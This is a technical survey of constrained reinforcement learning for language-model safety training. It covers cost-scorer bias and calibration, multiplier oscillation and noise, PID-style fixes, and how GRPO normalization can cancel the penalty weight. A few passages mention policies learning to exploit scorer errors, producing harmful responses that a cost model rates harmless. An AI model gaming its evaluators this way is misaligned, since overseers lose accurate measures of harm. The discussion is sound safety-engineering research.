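A constant bias is easy to fix by adjusting the budget. If a scorer always overstates refusals by 0.16, a budget of 0.26 on its scale is a true budget of 0.10. Han tried this budget for refusals, and the refusal multiplier fell to zero, as it should. The harm score was harder to correct because it understated harm at first and overstated it later.

A scorer can produce this pattern without changing at all. Suppose it gives harmful responses an average score of 0.60 and harmless ones 0.05. Its reported rate is

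ĥ = 0.60h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.55h

The harm rate measured by the cost score is 38% when the true rate is 60% (a bias of −0.22) and about 8% when the true rate is 5% (a bias of +0.03). With a budget of 0.10, the model would settle at a true rate of about 9%, so the bias looks minor at the end of training. At the start, though, the measured rate exceeds the budget by 0.28 instead of the true 0.50, so the multiplier rises little more than half as fast as it should. In an 80-step run, that delay can affect the final model, which may be why calibrating the harm score helped.

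If those two averages were known and stayed fixed, a developer could solve the equation for h. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes using this approach, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how much of a platform's content breaks its rules. It also shows why very small budgets are difficult. If the true rate is 0.1%, and a classifier catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured rate is 90% too high.

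An isotonic map has a related problem because it records how often responses with a given score were harmful in the labeled sample. If fewer responses with that score are harmful as the model becomes safer, the map overstates harm. Labels from only the starting model would reflect its high harm rate. Sampling from a whole run adds the kinds of responses the model gives as it improves, though a run without a budget may not produce every kind of response that a constrained run will.

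Agnihotri and Kapoor found that a judge's bias depended on the mixture of problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using the judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from other models. On a broad set of problems, the judge's average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training. On problems that the starting model usually failed, the average was 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17, although the judge's AUROC was still 0.89.

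The model still improved on those hard problems, but the same bias would do much more harm to training with a multiplier. If a harm score were biased by +0.11, no model could meet a budget of 0.10. Even the smaller error on the broad set, −0.05, would make a harm rate of 15% look like 10%.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking a calibration on each new model by labeling a small sample and testing whether the average difference between labels and calibrated scores is zero. In their experiments, a calibration fitted on one chatbot's answers worked for three others but overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. The model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so developers would need to repeat this check. The size of the sample limits how small a bias they can detect. With 200 labels and a true harm rate of 10%, the labeled rate has a margin of error of about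 4 percentage points, so the check could catch Han's refusal bias of 0.16 but not a bias of 0.02.

Longer training could create a different bias. As the model learns to lower its cost score, it may start producing responses that the scorer wrongly rates as harmless, so b becomes negative and the true harm rate settles above the budget. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this effect in control tasks, where a standard Lagrangian method badly underestimated costs and exceeded its limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) warns that such underestimates lead directly to violations. The 2024 paper corrects for this by training several cost estimators and using their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which deliberately overstates uncertain costs. Han's calibrated scores showed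 no large drift of this kind, but 80 steps may be too few for it to develop.

### Checks with other judges

Han fitted the maps to labels from Qwen3.8-Max and used the same model to measure harm on the test prompts. If that model consistently misses some kind of harm, the map will have the same error and the test won't detect it. Han therefore fitted another map to labels from Llama-3.3-70B, which comes from a different developer. With unscaled advantages, harm over three seeds was 6.6% using the Llama labels and 6.1% using the original ones, both well below the 11.9% for raw scores.

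Han also evaluated the finished models with the image-reading judge and the human-label estimates from the budget sweep. These results come from one seed with unscaled advantages.

| Measured by | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Text judge, also used to fit the map | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Image-reading judge | 20.8% | 12.6% |
| Estimate from human labels | 13.6% | 8.2% |

All three measurements show a clear reduction, which is good evidence that calibration lowered harm. They agree less on the final rate. The text judge flagged only 72% of the responses that the human annotator called harmful, so a score calibrated to that judge probably understates harm slightly. The human labels also came from just one annotator.

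The evidence comes mostly from a model with 2 billion parameters. Han also tested a model with 8 billion, which already met the budget before the penalty had any effect. The calibrated multiplier correctly stayed inactive, while the budget with raw scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. This shows that a biased budget can hurt a model that didn't need one, but how much calibration would help a large model that starts well over budget is still unknown.

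### Unbounded cost scores

Han's scores are probabilities, but Dai and colleagues' cost scores have no upper or lower limit. The fixed-point argument still works if b is the average difference between the cost model's scores and those of an error-free model on the same scale. With a budget of −3, training settles where the error-free model's average score is −4 if the cost model's scores are 1 point too high, and −2 if they are 1 point too low.

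However, nobody can directly measure b on such a scale. An annotator can label a response harmful but can't say that its correct score is −3. Labels give the harm rate, which an average score doesn't determine. For this reason, when Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tune models on example responses in *Beyond Average Safety*, they limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount, rather than limiting an average.

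*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) plots the average cost during Safe RLHF training alongside the number of unsafe responses in each batch of 128. Comparing the two curves makes it easy to see when the average is good but many responses are unsafe. But a response counts as unsafe whenever its cost is above zero, so if the cost model's zero point is wrong, both curves are wrong.

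A developer could fit a function that predicts the frequency of harm labels from cost scores, then set the budget as a rate of harm labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates this rate differently, by combining a small set of human labels, many labels from a model, and limits on how often that model errs. In a test on Safe RLHF data, its estimates had about 9% lower mean squared error than those of the best existing methods. No published work has tested either approach inside a Safe RLHF multiplier update.

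Han's method would also need a change to work in Safe RLHF. On harmful prompts, Han's base reward includes the raw harm score, which preserves the ranking of responses when the isotonic map creates ties. Safe RLHF's base reward measures only helpfulness, so the policy learns which responses are more harmful only from the penalty. An isotonic map in the penalty could erase those differences. The obvious alternative is to keep the raw cost in the penalty and use the mapped score only to update the multiplier.

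*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) uses a similar division for classifiers that must meet limits on rates, such as the share of people they accept. A rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the classifier trains on a smooth substitute while the multiplier responds to the actual rate. The two updates optimize different functions, so the usual argument for the Lagrangian doesn't apply directly. The paper still reports good accuracy with the constraints met.

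*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. It requires the new model to exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference does. Applying the same increasing function to all the scores leaves this condition unchanged, so distortions like Han's powers would not affect it. The condition doesn't set an acceptable harm rate, though, so a model can satisfy it and still be very harmful if the reference model is.

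## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and what does noise in the cost estimate do?

Even with an unbiased scorer, the multiplier may not settle. The update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until cost is back at the budget, and by then λ is too high. Each cost estimate also comes from a limited sample of responses, which adds random error to every update.

### The delay

Under the basic rule, λ is its starting value plus α times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget (unless it hits zero or the cap). It rises whenever cost is over budget, even if cost is already falling fast, and peaks as cost returns to the budget. The penalty is therefore strongest when cost no longer needs to fall, and it pushes cost below the budget. λ then falls gradually while cost is under budget and reaches its lowest point as cost climbs back to the budget, and the cycle starts again.

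Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. Engineers call a controller that responds only to accumulated error an integral controller. When it is badly tuned, its output swings a quarter of a cycle behind the error. Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals without touching hazards. In one task, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind.

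### A two-variable model

A simple model shows when the swings die out. Suppose each policy update adds

η · (r − λc − β log(π/π_ref))

to the log-probability of each response and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the natural policy gradient, an idealized update that Li and colleagues treat PPO as approximating. The policy's step size is η.

Let ΔC be expected cost minus the budget, and let Δλ be the multiplier minus its correct value. Near the solution, one update changes them by

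change in ΔC = −ηβ · ΔC − ηV · Δλ

change in Δλ = α · ΔC

V is again the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt. In the first line, the term with V is the effect of the cost penalty. If λ is too high, costly responses lose probability, and the average cost falls faster when costs vary more. The term with β is the effect of the KL penalty, which removes a fraction ηβ of the deviation at each update. The second line is the multiplier rule.

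If the steps are small, the two lines combine into one equation:

ΔC″ + ηβ · ΔC′ + αηV · ΔC = 0

This is also the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. The KL penalty is the friction, and the multiplier is the spring. Cost swings back and forth across the budget, or is "underdamped", when (ηβ)² < 4αηV, which means

α > ηβ²/(4V)

Below that value, cost approaches the budget without repeated swings. Without a KL penalty there is no damping, so every α above zero produces oscillation, and a smaller α only makes the cycle longer.

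Real training moves in steps, which makes the swings worse. In the training loop described earlier, the policy and multiplier updates both use the same batch, so each update relies on a slightly old version of the other. The swings then shrink only if αV < β. If αV > β, they grow until something outside the linear model, such as the floor at zero, stops them. Updating λ first and using the new value immediately in the policy update avoids this growth when steps are small, but the swings still don't shrink without a KL penalty.

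The two-response example with a budget of 0 shows the effect of friction. The correct multiplier is 0.5, and the model should give each answer half the time. In the earlier version, the model responded fully to each new λ, but here the policy moves gradually, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Both runs start at λ = 0 with the two answers equally likely.

| Updates | λ, no KL penalty | Full help, no KL penalty | λ, β = 1 | Full help, β = 1 |
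|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 97% | 0.47 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.58 | 40% |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.46 | 51% |
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 0.51 | 51% |

Without a KL penalty, λ passes its correct value by the fifth update, but the model still gives full help 97% of the time. Cost stays over budget for several more updates, so λ climbs to more than twice the correct value. The model then almost never gives full help. After 23 updates, λ and the rate of full help are nearly back where they started, and the cycle repeats.

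With β = 1, the first overshoot is small and the run settles. V is 4 at the solution, so the swings shrink for any α below β/V = 0.25. With β = 0.1, that limit falls to 0.025, so α = 0.1 would make the swings grow.

Li and colleagues' two-response problem is consistent with this condition. One response has reward 1 and cost 0.7, and the other has reward 0 and cost −0.3. The budget is 0, so the model may give the first response at most 30% of the time. They used β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. V is 0.21, so αV is about 0.13, well above β. The standard updates diverged.

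These thresholds are only a guide for a large network because its updates don't follow the idealized rule exactly. Stooke and colleagues derive a more general version from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In a language model, the KL penalty supplies much of that curvature.

### How noisy is the cost estimate?

A scorer's bias shifts the level at which cost settles (see the previous section). Sampling noise averages out to zero, but it makes individual updates unreliable.

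The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, which gives the earlier figure of 0.35 for 128 responses and a standard deviation of 4. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true expected cost is 0.1 over the budget, the estimate will be under budget 39% of the time, and λ will move the wrong way. The chance of a wrong move falls to 8% when the expected cost is 0.5 over budget and to 0.2% when it is 1 over.

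The real error can be larger because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt. If the costs within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for 128 responses would be 0.43.

Cost scores between 0 and 1 have smaller errors, but their budgets are also smaller. If 10% of responses are harmful and the scorer labels each response yes or no, the standard error of the estimated rate from 128 responses is 2.7 percentage points. That is more than a quarter of a 10% budget and more than twice a 1% budget.

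The multiplier accumulates these errors. With α = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.35, each update adds a random 0.035 or so to λ, and the policy follows. In the two-variable model with small steps, the true expected cost ends up wandering around the budget with a standard deviation of about

s · √(αV/(2β))

where s is the standard error of each estimate. Doubling α or halving β therefore increases the wandering by about 40%. The settings that reduce oscillation also make training less sensitive to noise.

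### What does a moving average cost?

Averaging over several batches reduces noise but uses older scores. With the same standard deviation of 4, Du and colleagues' eight-batch average lowers the standard error from 1.0 for a single batch to 0.35, but its scores are 3.5 steps old on average.

Delay works against friction. If the multiplier responds to the cost of D updates ago, the friction in the two-variable model falls from about ηβ to

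η(β − αVD)

Using the same batch for both updates is a delay of one step, which gives the stability condition αV < β. In the two-response example with β = 1, an eight-step average lowers the largest stable α from 0.25 to about 0.09. The run in the table with α = 0.1, which settled, would keep oscillating with this average.

A longer average therefore requires a smaller α. Sampling more responses at each step reduces noise without the delay, but it takes more computation.

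### The floor at zero

Noise can also create a penalty when none is necessary. Suppose λ is zero and the true cost is exactly at the budget. Half of the estimates will be too high and raise λ. The other half will be too low, but they can't push λ below zero, so λ rises on average.

If cost is under budget by a margin m, the multiplier drifts back toward zero between these upward errors. When errors are independent and the model doesn't react to them, the long-run average of λ is at most

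αs²/(2m)

With α = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, this limit is 0.06 if the standard error is 0.35, and 0.5 if it is 1.0. In the second case the actual average is about 0.44, nearly the multiplier that a binding budget needs in the two-response example. A small positive λ late in training can therefore come from noise around a slack budget. In that case, larger batches or a smaller α should lower its average.

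The cap has the opposite effect. Noise can push λ below the cap but not above it, so a saturated multiplier averages slightly less than the cap.

### The logarithmic update in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues avoid the floor with the logarithmic update described earlier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(ĉ − τ)

The extra λ appears because they take the gradient with respect to ln λ instead of λ. Each update multiplies λ by exp(αλ(ĉ − τ)), so a large multiplier changes by a larger percentage than a small one. If cost stays over budget by a constant gap g, then after k updates

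λ ≈ λ₀/(1 − αλ₀gk)

where λ₀ is the starting value. This grows faster than an exponential, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With λ₀ = 1, α = 0.01 and a gap of 1, the first doubling takes about 50 updates, the second 25 and the third 13. If nothing brings cost down, λ becomes enormous soon after 100 updates.

When cost is under budget, the sign in the denominator changes, so λ falls more and more slowly. It is equally slow to rise again from a low value. With α = 0.04 and cost one unit over budget, λ needs about 475 updates to rise from 0.05 to 1, compared with 24 under the basic rule with the same α. A long period of safe behavior can therefore leave the model with almost no penalty if harmful behavior returns, for instance because the prompts change.

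The settings for the three rounds imply quite different speeds:

| Round | Starting λ | α | Updates to double λ, cost 1 over budget | Updates to halve λ, cost 1 under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 13 | 25 |

Near the solution, the logarithmic rule behaves like the basic rule with a step size of αλ². A budget that requires λ = 5 has 25 times the effective step size of one that requires λ = 1, so a setting that was stable for a loose budget may oscillate for a tight one. Noise in the cost estimate also has a larger effect when λ is high. Du and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 and started λ at 2. With those values, an estimate that is too high by a standard error of 0.35 multiplies λ by 1.4 in one update.

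The logarithmic rule works the same on any cost scale if the developer rescales the starting λ. The basic rule's effective step grows with the square of the scale, so switching from cost scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 to scores with a standard deviation of 4 makes the same α behave as if it were 100 times as large.

The logarithmic rule depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards and β are ten times as large, the correct λ is also ten times as large, and ln λ moves ten times as fast for the same gap. Under the basic rule, the multiplier would move ten times too slowly.

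Dai and colleagues also affect friction by splitting the KL penalty, subtracting half from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. After they divide the whole update by 1 + λ, the penalty's weight is β/2 for every λ. If they had put the whole penalty in the reward, a large multiplier would have weakened it. They also trained on ordinary instruction examples alongside this, which probably helps keep the model from drifting.

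### How much oscillation have researchers observed?

Direct measurements from language model safety training are scarce. Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of cost for only the first round. They present the plot as an example of λ falling once the model meets its budget, which avoids sacrificing helpfulness for more safety than necessary. They don't report how large or long any oscillations were, and averaging the cost would smooth out fast swings.

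The other runs described so far last only 20 steps (Du and colleagues) or 80 to 120 steps (Han), so a slow oscillation could easily go unnoticed in them.

Li and colleagues set out to produce instability in a model of realistic size. They started from Alpaca-7B, as Dai and colleagues did, and used the first Beaver reward and cost models with about 27,000 prompts. Their step size for ln λ was 0.5, which is 12 to 50 times the values Dai and colleagues used, and their learning rate for the policy was about five times as high. The standard updates ended with worse safety scores than a stabilized version. This is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can become unstable, but not that it does so with ordinary settings.

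Most of the evidence for sustained oscillation therefore comes from simulated robots. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the tasks they tried. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) also found that the basic updates oscillated on navigation tasks. They used ten random seeds per setting.

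These results may overstate the problem for language models. A robot policy usually starts from random behavior, so it lacks the damping from a KL penalty that holds a language model close to a competent starting model. The robot runs are also much longer. Those by Spoor and colleagues had 1,750 rounds of data collection, enough for many cycles. On the other hand, robot simulators measure costs directly, while a language model's cost model can drift during training and keep disturbing the multiplier.

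Oscillation during training didn't always hurt the final robot policy. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with many fixed values of λ to find the best one for each of four tasks. The automatically adjusted multiplier matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two. They attribute this to the different path training took. They also ask whether developers should use the best policy from the whole run instead of the last one. With a language model, this would mean saving checkpoints and measuring each one's cost on a fresh, large sample.

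### Adding friction to the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier:

λ = K_P · (current gap) + K_I · (sum of past gaps) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)

with negative results replaced by zero. Engineers call this proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. With K_P and K_D set to zero, it is the basic rule, and K_I is its α.

The proportional term lets λ fall as soon as cost does, even while the sum is still high. In the two-variable model, it increases the friction from ηβ to η(β + K_P V), which has the same effect near the solution as a stronger KL penalty. But it doesn't hold the model closer to its starting point, because the term is zero when cost equals the budget. The derivative term responds only when cost is rising, so it can raise the penalty before the model goes over budget.

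In a task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot in a similar task. Stooke and colleagues ran each setting four times. The proportional term improved the trade-off between violations and reward in all four environments where they measured it.

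Other teams' results with PID are less encouraging. Spoor and colleagues used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. Their updates were smoother but didn't consistently reduce violations or increase reward, and they conclude that the method needs careful tuning. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the basic update after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had higher costs with PID (at least 83, compared with 64).

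Noise in the cost estimate may be part of the reason the multiplier oscillates. The proportional term passes each estimate's error straight into λ, and the derivative term uses the difference between two noisy estimates. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.35, the difference has a standard error of about 0.5, which may be much larger than the real change in cost between updates. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms to reduce this noise, but smoothing brings back some of the delay.

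The sum of past gaps can also become very large if the model starts far over budget. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of past gaps, which can't exceed the largest gap. However, if cost stayed at the budget, the average would fall to zero, and so would the penalty. When the budget binds, cost therefore settles above it by λ*/(K_P + K_I), where λ* is the multiplier needed to hold cost at that level. An ordinary sum avoids this error because it keeps its value when the gap is zero.

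Li and colleagues use optimistic updates, which try to anticipate the next gap. In their language model experiment, they replace the latest gap g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1}

If the gap has fallen from 3 to 2, the update uses a corrected gap of 2 + (2 − 3) = 1. These corrected gaps add up to the ordinary sum of gaps plus the current gap, so the rule is equivalent to proportional–integral control of ln λ with K_P = K_I. It requires storing only the previous gap, so it adds almost no overhead to training.

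For an idealized version that also corrects the policy updates, they prove that the final policy and multiplier approach the solution at a steady percentage rate, whereas standard guarantees often cover only the average over a run. For a neural network, they prove only that training gets near the solution, within a distance that depends on the errors in the policy updates.

In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard one on both reward and safety. The comparison used deliberately aggressive step sizes, so it doesn't show that optimism would beat the standard rule with a smaller α. The experiment also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so both versions could have learned to exploit those models' errors.

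### Step sizes, caps and squashing functions

Theory and the robot experiments seem to support opposite choices of the step size α. Proofs of convergence usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, and in the two-variable model a small enough α prevents oscillation if there is a KL penalty. But Stooke and colleagues found that raising α made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared.

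The model accounts for both results. When friction is weak and λ starts at the wrong value, the size of the swings in cost is proportional to √(ηV/α), so a faster multiplier corrects the error before cost has moved far. But a faster multiplier also responds more to noise and delay. In the robot experiments, the fastest setting made λ swing between extremes and lowered the final reward. A slower multiplier is safer for the final model if it has enough time to settle, and a better starting value of λ reduces the swings at any speed.

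Stooke and colleagues point out that if rewards are ten times as large, the correct λ and all the controller's settings must also be ten times as large. They avoided this retuning by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training curves for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 then nearly coincided.

A cap limits how far λ can overshoot, and it also shortens the recovery if the code stores the capped value. If the code keeps an uncapped sum and caps only the penalty, the sum can keep growing past the cap, and the penalty will stay at its maximum long after cost has fallen. Engineers call this windup. The cap must still be higher than the multiplier the budget requires, or λ will saturate.

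Squashing functions, which replace the hard cap with a smooth curve, can cause the same problem. One example is λ = 10 · tanh(z), where the training code updates z and λ levels off below 10. If z starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per update for 30 updates, it reaches 3 and λ reaches 9.95. If cost then drops under budget and z falls by 0.1 per update, λ takes about 25 updates to fall to 5. A hard-capped multiplier with the same initial speed, about 1 per update, would take five. The squashed multiplier is slower because the curve is nearly flat at high z, where even large changes in z barely change λ.

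Stooke and colleagues suggest directly controlling u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the policy update that comes from cost, which lies between 0 and 1. If the code stores u itself and clips it to this range, no excess builds up beyond the limits that later updates would have to reverse before u could move. They left testing direct control of u to future work.

### A collapse in training for shorter answers

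An example from outside safety training shows that changing the multiplier rule isn't always the best remedy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with a budget B for the average length of their answers, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). They first used a linear cost, where L is the length of an answer:

c = (L − B)/B

During training with a budget of 550 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 40% to 8%, and its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens on average. The model later recovered, and its final accuracy on four benchmarks was 37.2%, almost the same as with the improved method. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, also collapsed early in training with a budget of 1,500 tokens. It recovered most of its accuracy but used 3,281 tokens per answer on the benchmarks, compared with 2,119 with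 the improved method.

The linear cost rewards an answer for every token it saves, even when the answer is already well within budget. While λ is above zero, a model can raise its score by making short answers even shorter, and the multiplier reduces this pressure only after the average length has fallen under budget. By then, the model may have stopped solving the problems.

Liu and colleagues changed the cost in the policy update to

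c = max((L − B)/B, 0)

All answers within the budget now have the same cost, so the model gains nothing by making them shorter. The multiplier still uses the ordinary average length, so it falls when the model is under budget. This change prevented the collapse.

They also capped λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer allowed. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the cap keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. With both changes, the step size mattered little. On DeepScaleR, step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 gave final accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and average lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens.

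Clipping the cost means that the policy no longer optimizes the original Lagrangian. Very short answers could offset long ones in the average, but the clipped cost ignores this offset. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, this reduces the reward by at most B/L_max. With a budget B of 1,500 and a maximum L_max of about 4,000, that limit is 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they acknowledge that the real loss is often much smaller.

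A harm score could cause a similar collapse if refusals have the lowest cost, since a model under a heavy penalty could lower its average by refusing harmless requests. Clipping would remove the reward for lowering the score of a safe response further, but it would require a reliable cut-off for single responses, which a budget on average cost doesn't provide. For example, a budget of −3 would make a poor cut-off if many harmless responses score −2. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on length, which a program can count exactly.

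## Does a larger multiplier reach the model's update?

Raising the multiplier λ should make training reduce cost more strongly. Stooke and colleagues rely on this in their control model, where each policy update is the sum of a term that doesn't depend on λ and a cost-lowering step multiplied by λ. But most training code also rescales the update to keep its size steady, which can remove some or all of the effect of λ. The multiplier can then rise throughout a run without changing what the model learns.

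### The division by 1 + λ in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues divide the combined policy update by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Rise in cost weight per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.008 |

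The division limits the size of the step without changing the trade-off between reward and cost, because the cost weight is still λ times the reward weight. When λ rises from 1 to 10, the cost part of the update less than doubles instead of growing tenfold.

When λ is already high, raising it mostly shrinks the reward weight. Raising λ from 5 to 10 increases the cost weight by 9% and cuts the reward weight by 45%. Raising it from 10 to 100 increases the cost weight by only another 9%. A plot of λ/(1 + λ) therefore shows the pressure on cost better than a plot of λ.

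The optimizer also affects how much the division matters. Adam, a common choice, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole update by a constant has little lasting effect. But the division still changes the balance between the terms it applies to and any others. Dai and colleagues also train on ordinary instruction examples, which have an undivided weight of 8 in the first round. At λ = 10, the cost term would have a weight of 0.91 with the division and 10 without it, against 8 for the instruction examples.

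The KL penalty keeps a weight of β/2 for every λ, so it grows relative to the reward as λ rises. Training at a given λ is equivalent to maximizing r − λc with a KL coefficient of (1 + λ)β/2. With β = 0.1, that coefficient is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 10. Some budgets are therefore out of reach in principle, however large λ becomes, but this limit is loose for Safe RLHF because its cost scores span a wide range. Even with an infinite λ, the ideal policy would shift the odds between two responses by a factor of e²⁰ for each point of cost between them. The limit could matter for scores between 0 and 1, where a gap of 0.1 would shift the odds by a factor of only about 7.

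### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Han shows that this division can remove λ completely.

On a harmful prompt, Han's base reward is 1 − p, where p is the harm score. The budget subtracts a further λp, so the reward for response i is

r_i = 1 − (1 + λ)p_i

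Its distance from the group average is −(1 + λ)(p_i − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. The standard deviation of the rewards is (1 + λ) times the standard deviation of p. Dividing one by the other gives the advantage:

A_i = −(1 + λ)(p_i − p̄) / [(1 + λ) · std(p)] = −(p_i − p̄) / std(p)

The factor 1 + λ appears above and below the line, so it cancels. Four responses with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 confirm this:

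| Harm score | Reward, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 4 | Advantage, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −3 | −1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −2 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 |

The rewards spread out five times as far, but the advantages are identical. On harmful prompts, the model gets the same update as it would with no budget. If that update doesn't bring the cost down to the budget, λ keeps rising without changing the update.

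The cancellation is exact only when the reward and the penalty use the same score. If the penalty uses a calibrated score, λ can change the spacing between advantages but not their order, because the calibration map never decreases. λ also can't make the advantages larger overall, because their standard deviation is always 1.

### Several terms with one denominator

When the reward measures something else, such as helpfulness, λ does affect which responses come out ahead. Girgis and colleagues analyze this case. Let z(·) be a score after subtracting its group average and dividing by its group standard deviation, σ. If the code first combines the terms into S = r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ and then standardizes S, the advantage is

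A = (σ_r/σ_S) · z(r) − (λ₁σ₁/σ_S) · z(c₁) − (λ₂σ₂/σ_S) · z(c₂)

The effective weight on each standardized cost is λσ/σ_S instead of λ. The denominator σ_S is the same for all the terms and depends on every multiplier and on the correlations between the scores. Suppose the reward and the two costs are uncorrelated, their standard deviations are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and λ₂ stays at 1.

| Effective weight on | λ₁ = 1 | λ₁ = 4 |
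|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Cost 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Cost 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Quadrupling λ₁ only doubles the effective weight on its own cost, and it halves the weights on the reward and on the other cost.

Within one group, this is less harmful than it looks. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the denominator scales the whole group's update by one number and leaves the ratios between the original weights unchanged. In the example, the reward still counts ten times as much as the second cost. The distortion comes from adding up groups with different denominators.

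Group scaling distorts the multiplier's effect most when one term doesn't vary within a group. Suppose a car leaves the road too often, so training has raised the multiplier and cut the weight on progress to 0.01. In a scene where every sampled path stays on the road, the cost is constant and only progress varies. The standard deviation of the combined score is then 0.01 times that of progress. Dividing by it cancels the 0.01 weight, so the model trains on progress at full strength despite the large multiplier. In the same way, a small multiplier can produce a full-strength penalty on cost wherever the reward is constant.

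### Two repairs

Girgis and colleagues standardize each term separately and then apply the weights:

A = z(r) − λ₁ · z(c₁) − λ₂ · z(c₂)

Now λ₁ affects only its own term. On Han's harmful prompts with raw scores, this gives −(1 + λ) · z(p), which still depends on the multiplier.

The drawback is that λ now compares standard deviations of reward and cost, which differ from prompt to prompt, rather than points. With λ = 1 and a reward spread of 1, a point of cost offsets 10 points of reward in a group where the costs have a spread of 0.1, but only half a point where they have a spread of 2. A group whose harm scores run from 0.01 to 0.03 affects the model's update as much as one whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, even if the small differences are noise. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. The multiplier update still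 uses the ordinary average cost, so the budget keeps its meaning, but training may not produce the most helpful model that meets it.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two other side effects of standardizing each term separately. A term that is constant within a group contributes nothing, and positively correlated terms reinforce one another, so if two costs measure nearly the same harm, that harm is counted almost twice.

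Some methods standardize separately and then normalize the sum. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes the sum across the batch so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards, and *Faithful GRPO* (2026) also normalizes the combined advantage. Normalizing the sum brings back a shared denominator, which limits how much a larger λ can enlarge the update.

The other repair is to subtract the group average and not divide at all:

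A = (r − r̄) − λ(c − c̄)

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps the original exchange rate, and on Han's harmful prompts the update grows in proportion to 1 + λ. However, the size of the update then depends on the units of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so leaving out the division at least halves the advantages and slows learning unless the developer raises the learning rate. Cost scores that range over 20 points would have the opposite problem, especially with a large λ.

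Hu and colleagues' own method is a possible compromise. It divides the combined reward by a number that depends on the correlations between the terms but not on their scales. Raising a positive λ rescales a term without changing its correlations, so the larger multiplier would reach the update. Their code-generation experiments used fixed weights, so they don't test this.

### Evidence from Constrained GRPO

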